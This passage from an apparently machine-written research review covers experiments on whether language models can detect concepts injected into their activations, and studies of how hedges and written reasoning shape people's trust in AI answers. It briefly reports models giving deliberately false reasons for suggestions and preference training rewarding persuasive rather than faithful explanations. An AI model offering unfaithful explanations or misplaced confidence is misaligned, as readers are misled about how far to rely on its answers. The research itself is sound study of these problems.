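Macar and colleagues found that training without such labels can also change detection. They started with a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, and trained copies of it further in several ways. Each score below is the rate at which a copy reported an injection when there was one, minus the rate at which it reported one when there was none.

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
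|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred reply of each pair | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected reply | −16.2 |
| Learning to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one | +14.4 |
| The same with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |

A negative score means the model claimed injections more often when there were none than when there were some. Training the model to imitate replies did not help, whether the replies were good or bad. Direct preference optimisation helped, but only when the preferences were intact. Lindsey had earlier found that models with no assistant training could not do the task at all, which fits the idea that the later stages of training bring out the ability.

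Hahami and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning successfully, so the method itself is not the obstacle. Their labels recorded something that was true of the model at that moment, whereas a well-written reply in a preference dataset contains no information about the activations of the model trained to imitate it. This is the difference between own-answer and generic labels, and the results are consistent with the argument from the loss. But they come from different models and tasks, so they test that argument only indirectly.

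### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues have raised two objections to claims that models can report on their activations, each aimed at different experiments. One applies to work by Ji-An and colleagues and by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models learn from examples in a prompt to predict a label computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a classifier could predict the labels from the input alone.

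For Ji-An and colleagues' experiment, the classifier received only the word embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. With the same number of examples as the model, it predicted the labels at least as well. For Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' experiment with names such as "France" and "Rome", described earlier, the classifier trained on more than the 30 examples the models received. Its success therefore shows only that the answer was available without the models' later activations, not that the classifier learns better than the models do.

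Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for one of the names and found that the model's predictions shifted. Singh and colleagues reply that any calculation based on the names would shift if the model's representation of them changed. An intervention can therefore change a report even when the model is working out its answer from the text. The same caution applies to experiments that change a model's activations and observe its stated confidence.

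This objection does not apply to concept injection. The text is the same with and without an injection, so a classifier that reads only the text cannot tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues agree that this design guarantees privileged access.

### Anything unusual

Their other objection is to Lindsey. On every trial with an injection, someone has altered the model's activations and the model is also in an unusual state. A model that detects only the unusual state would give the same answers as one that detects the alteration.

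To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection but an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They used open models instead of Claude because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations.

When the only choices were "injected thought" and "no injected thought", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B performed much as Claude had, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injected thought after the unusual prompt. That might have been the closest answer available, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-way test and failed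 the three-way one. No model passed both tests with the same wording of the instructions.

Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting injections doesn't prove a model can introspect, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of trial. They exclude fine-tuned models from their experiments because training might build a mechanism for that one task.

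Confusing the effects of a prompt with those of an injection matters less when a model reports doubt than when it introspects in the strict sense. If a misleading passage in the prompt makes the model uncertain whether the answer is 20 or 19, its stated confidence should fall, and it should fall by the same amount if an experimenter causes that uncertainty directly. The report has to track the uncertainty but does not have to identify its cause. It would be useless if it responded to any unusual state, because many unusual states involve no uncertainty about the answer.

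Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) answer the objection in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They hold that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. They therefore do not treat anomaly detection as a rival explanation. In the task they designed to meet the earlier criticisms, the text stays the same, the injection is at one of ten tokens, and the model must name the position or answer "none". Only the first token of the reply counts. They did not train the models.

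| Model | Names the right position | Answers "none" when there is no injection | Same, for the least favourable set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results depended heavily on how the prompt labelled the positions. When it used the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in nearly 87% of the trials that had none. The first column also overstates the models' accuracy, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials.

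They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When Zou and colleagues made these later heads attend to a different position, that position became the most common answer, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

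The two groups also interact. When the middle heads were set to the activity they would have had without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the location. Supplying the later heads with a location did not fully restore the reports. The location is therefore not enough to produce an answer, and something else in the model has to enable the report. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the report is more than the disturbance put into words. However, Singh and colleagues require a process that represents the model's states as such, and a gate that opens when certain patterns appear need not do that.

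The evidence fits a detection mechanism that responds to meaningful but out-of-place content, not the simplest alternative, one that responds to unusually large activations. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, the models located them less often than chance. Lindsey had to use much stronger random vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Singh and colleagues' results are also consistent with a mechanism that responds to out-of-place content.

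Such an alarm would explain why models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content, a pattern that *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes in its review of this research. But the alarm could not supply the alternatives in a self-scrutiny narrative.

### A year of replications

In *LLM Introspection* (Eleos AI, December 2026), Shiller reran existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like access to internal states.

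Models often learn to deny having mental states. A model that has learned this may answer "no" whatever its activations contain, so its denials are poor evidence that it detected nothing. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and that less restrictive versions of them did better. Training may therefore increase reported detections by making a model more willing to report, without changing what it can detect. Fonseca Rivera's result is harder to explain this way, because the model also had to name the concept, and its false alarms fell.

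Shiller considers the matter unsettled. The models most likely to introspect are ones that only their developers can examine in this way, and Shiller argues that because open models behave similarly for simpler reasons, those developers now have to show that their models are different. Lindsey's control questions reveal one such difference, because Opus 4.1 passed a check that Llama 3.1 8B failed. But no one outside its developer has been able to run the three-way test on Opus 4.1.

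### From a planted concept to ordinary doubt

The training experiments remove one reason for pessimism about self-scrutiny narratives, the worry that their fixed wording prevents them from connecting doubt to uncertainty. Fine-tuning on a fixed sentence with one slot can make the slot's content depend on the model's activations, and this dependence can extend to concepts absent from the training data. Models with as few as a billion parameters learned this.

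The labels made success much easier here than it would be for doubt. In the earlier example of 100 questions, using internal state saved only 0.70 bits per decision more than using the question alone, compared with up to 3.32 bits for finding an injected sentence. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B found the right sentence only 28.3% of the time on average after training.

An injection is also a different kind of state from uncertainty. The experimenter adds it from outside, often at a strength chosen to make it noticeable, and the prompt describes what to look for. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. When a model wavers between 20 and 19 for Ken Noda's age, the wavering is part of its normal processing, so a mechanism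 that detects out-of-place content would have nothing to detect. That mechanism might respond to a strangely worded question that the model answers the same way every time.

Hahami and colleagues leave open whether their training helps models report natural states, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt. An experimenter could test this by asking ordinary questions of a model trained only to locate injections. If its stated confidence matched its answer distribution more closely than before the training, on questions that look equally hard, the training would have taught it something general about its own states. The weak transfer from finding an injection to comparing two of them gives little reason to expect that result. Training on uncertainty itself is more promising. The swap in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment suits that training better than a planted concept does, because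 the model produced the inserted activation while judging an ordinary answer.

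## How written self-scrutiny affects the people who read it

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt, whatever produced them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Training on self-scrutiny narratives will therefore change what people do with a model's answers, but whether this helps them depends on which answers the model expresses doubt about.

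### What a hedge is worth

The model described earlier is right on 45 of the 50 questions it answers consistently, but on only 15 of the 50 where its answers vary. In this example, 50 of the 100 questions look hard, including 40 of those where its answers vary. The table shows how many questions a reader would get right on average if they accepted every unhedged answer and used another source, such as a search engine or their own memory, for the rest.

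| Answers that carry a hedge | Other source is right 40% of the time | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The 50 that vary | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| The 50 on hard-looking questions | 59 | 69 | 79 |
| 50 at random | 50 | 60 | 70 |

When a reader looks up a hedged answer in another source, their chance of being right changes by g − a, where g is the accuracy of that source and a is the accuracy of the hedged answers. If the model hedges the answers that vary, a is only 30%, so almost any other source is an improvement. If it hedges at random, a is 60%, the model's overall accuracy, and the reader gains only if the other source is more accurate than the model. Even then, the reader could do equally well by choosing at random which answers to look up.

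Hedges on hard-looking questions help in two of the three columns, even though the model did not use information about its own state to place them. But a reader who can see that a question is hard could get much of the same benefit without the hedges.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from a model's explanations whether its answers are right. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore left out some of the information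 the models had about whether their answers were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some stopped there, and others continued with a short or long rationale. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with the long rationale and 0.57 with the opening phrase alone). The length of a self-scrutiny narrative could likewise raise readers' trust even when its words express doubt.

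Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues assigned the hedges without regard to the model's confidence. Both AUROC figures are lower than those for ordinary explanations, which suggests that arbitrary hedges distracted readers from any useful cues in the text, though the two experiments had different participants. When the researchers counted only cases where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

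Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Well-placed hedges helped participants identify which answers to distrust, but they had no more reliable source for the correct ones.

The effect of the reasoning's length may depend on the task. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), showing a model's reasoning raised agreement with it from 77.3% to 81.3% when the reasoning was brief and to 81.7% when it was extensive. Participants became more trusting even though they knew the model lacked an important piece of information.

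Visible hesitation does not reliably make people cautious either. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display a model's reasoning, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others became more trusting, because they felt they understood how the model had reached its result.

### The case for extra hedging

If people generally rely on models too much, even badly placed hedges might help. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. The study asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. The engine was right on half of the questions. For some participants, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".

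People who saw these first-person hedges agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. They were also more accurate (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

Random hedges can therefore help, but the study's conditions favored them. Participants could look up the answers, and people who never saw the AI were right 74.2% of the time, so they had a much better source than an AI with 50% accuracy. With the hedges, people were only about as accurate as they would have been without the AI.

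Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from people becoming warier of all answers, hedged or not. People who saw first-person hedges were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of questions without one, both about ten points above the accuracy of people who saw no hedges.

The effect of an individual hedge depended on whether the AI was right:

| Type of hedge | AI wrong: people's accuracy without and with a hedge | AI right: people's accuracy without and with a hedge |
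|---|---|---|
| First-person | 43.6%, 52.0% | 92.2%, 89.2% |
| Impersonal | 32.8%, 48.0% | 94.8%, 83.1% |

If people reacted the same way to an AI with accuracy a, a random first-person hedge would change their accuracy by 8.4(1 − a) − 3.0a percentage points. The hedge would help only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for an impersonal hedge. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis and leave out general wariness, but they show why random hedging reduces people's accuracy more as models improve.

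*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use an AI's advice when it states too much or too little confidence. The 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its average confidence was also 70%, by 7.2 points when it was 80% (overconfident) and by 6.5 points when it was 60% (underconfident).

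The underconfident AI did about as much harm as the overconfident one, because people rejected more of its correct suggestions. Only 29% of the participants who used it recognised that it was underconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the bias and gave them feedback. About three-quarters then recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, and their results did not improve significantly.

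With enough practice, people can correct for bias in an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, with feedback after each of 50 rounds. Between the first and last ten rounds, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. Even when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%.

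In all of these versions, however, the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. People can learn to read a model's "70 per cent" as 50, but they can't learn to correct for hedges placed at random. They also rarely get immediate feedback outside an experiment.

Generic doubt may be more useful when it comes with reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Without an explanation, participants accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. When another model supplied arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. Koriat and colleagues' participants similarly benefited from writing down reasons against their own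 answers.

Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only one that improved people's judgement, but their figures don't clearly show this. People who saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning were right just as often overall, and accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Each group had only 25 people, so a seven-point difference in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

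### Hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared hedges placed on errors with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one and places it. 210 people took the describer's position and decided whether to accept each move. Most could not see the board and had to rely on the AI's message. About 36% of the moves were right.

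| Message that participants read | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The same, with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

When the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to place the hedges, people rejected many more wrong moves and still accepted most of the right ones. When the model's uncertainty determined the placement, with the same wording, acceptance was about 18 points lower for right moves and 7 points lower for wrong ones than with the description alone. With about 42 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant, but people distinguished right from wrong moves significantly less well than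 when the hedges fell only on errors.

Poelitz and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by asking it how likely each available piece was to be the intended one and calculating the entropy of its reply. The hedges therefore reflected the model's stated beliefs, but on these moves those beliefs distinguished right from wrong no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, only slightly more often than moves overall (64%).

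In other tests, adding similar-looking pieces raised the model's error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed its stated uncertainty, because the model often moved its belief to a single lookalike. These mistakes are close to the "honest mistakes" that Yona and colleagues describe. Faithful doubt helps a reader avoid errors only to the extent that the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

The experiment probably overstates the harm of a misplaced hedge, since participants who did not accept a move could ask the AI to explain or verify it, and in practice a needless question may take only a little time. The precise description let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for, and they accepted fewer wrong moves even without a hedge. A self-scrutiny narrative may similarly help most when it gives the reader something to check.

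### From internal to perceived confidence

Readers can also get the wrong impression of how uncertain a model is, because calibration can be lost when the model puts its confidence into words or numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then hedges in words. The percentages that the models stated were the worst.

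The researchers asked native speakers to read 80 hedged sentences per language and give the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. Even a perfectly chosen hedge would therefore leave an English reader with a range more than 20 points wide. The differences between languages may come partly from the sentences, which GPT-5 mini generated for each language.

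Models also choose poorly among the available phrases. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe predictions with phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the uncertainty of those predictions with phrases from a second list. The models' choices were miscalibrated even when the prompt supplied the relevant statistics. A model could therefore have good access to its own uncertainty and still express it badly.

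The form of a warning can affect how often people check an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking individual words as uncertain increased agreement with the AI. Marking uncertain relations led people to click links or search the web less often and to report relying more on the AI. Self-scrutiny could have the same effect if it makes readers think the model has already checked the answer.

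### Why ratings cannot establish faithfulness

Developers often ask people whether a response sounds natural or helps them. Such ratings cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because the raters see the text but not the process behind it. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes 56.5% of the time for DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning and 83.0% of the time for one-sided arguments that a different model had written after seeing the answer.

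Participants also judged DeepSeek-R1's answers less accurately when they rated its reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 66.7% when they rated the reasoning unhelpful.

Readers have trouble recognising even deliberately false explanations. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to rate suggested headlines with different kinds of explanation. Some explanations came from a model instructed to give a false reason for its suggestion. When people rated responses one at a time, they trusted those with false reasons as much as the others. They ranked them lower only when they could compare responses side by side, and even then they may have been reacting to weaker writing rather than unfaithfulness.

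*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's written reasoning mainly tracked whether they agreed with its answer. People who trusted the reasoning more also noticed fewer of its errors. Training on human preferences could therefore reward persuasive explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models' explanations sound more confident than their internal probabilities justify.

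The raters who found RLMF's hedges more natural than the template-trained model's were likewise judging wording. The Noda passage would sound just as natural, and a reader might find it just as helpful, if it read "about 40 per cent" instead of "about 70 per cent". To tell which figure is faithful, the reader would have to compare them with the model's repeated answers.
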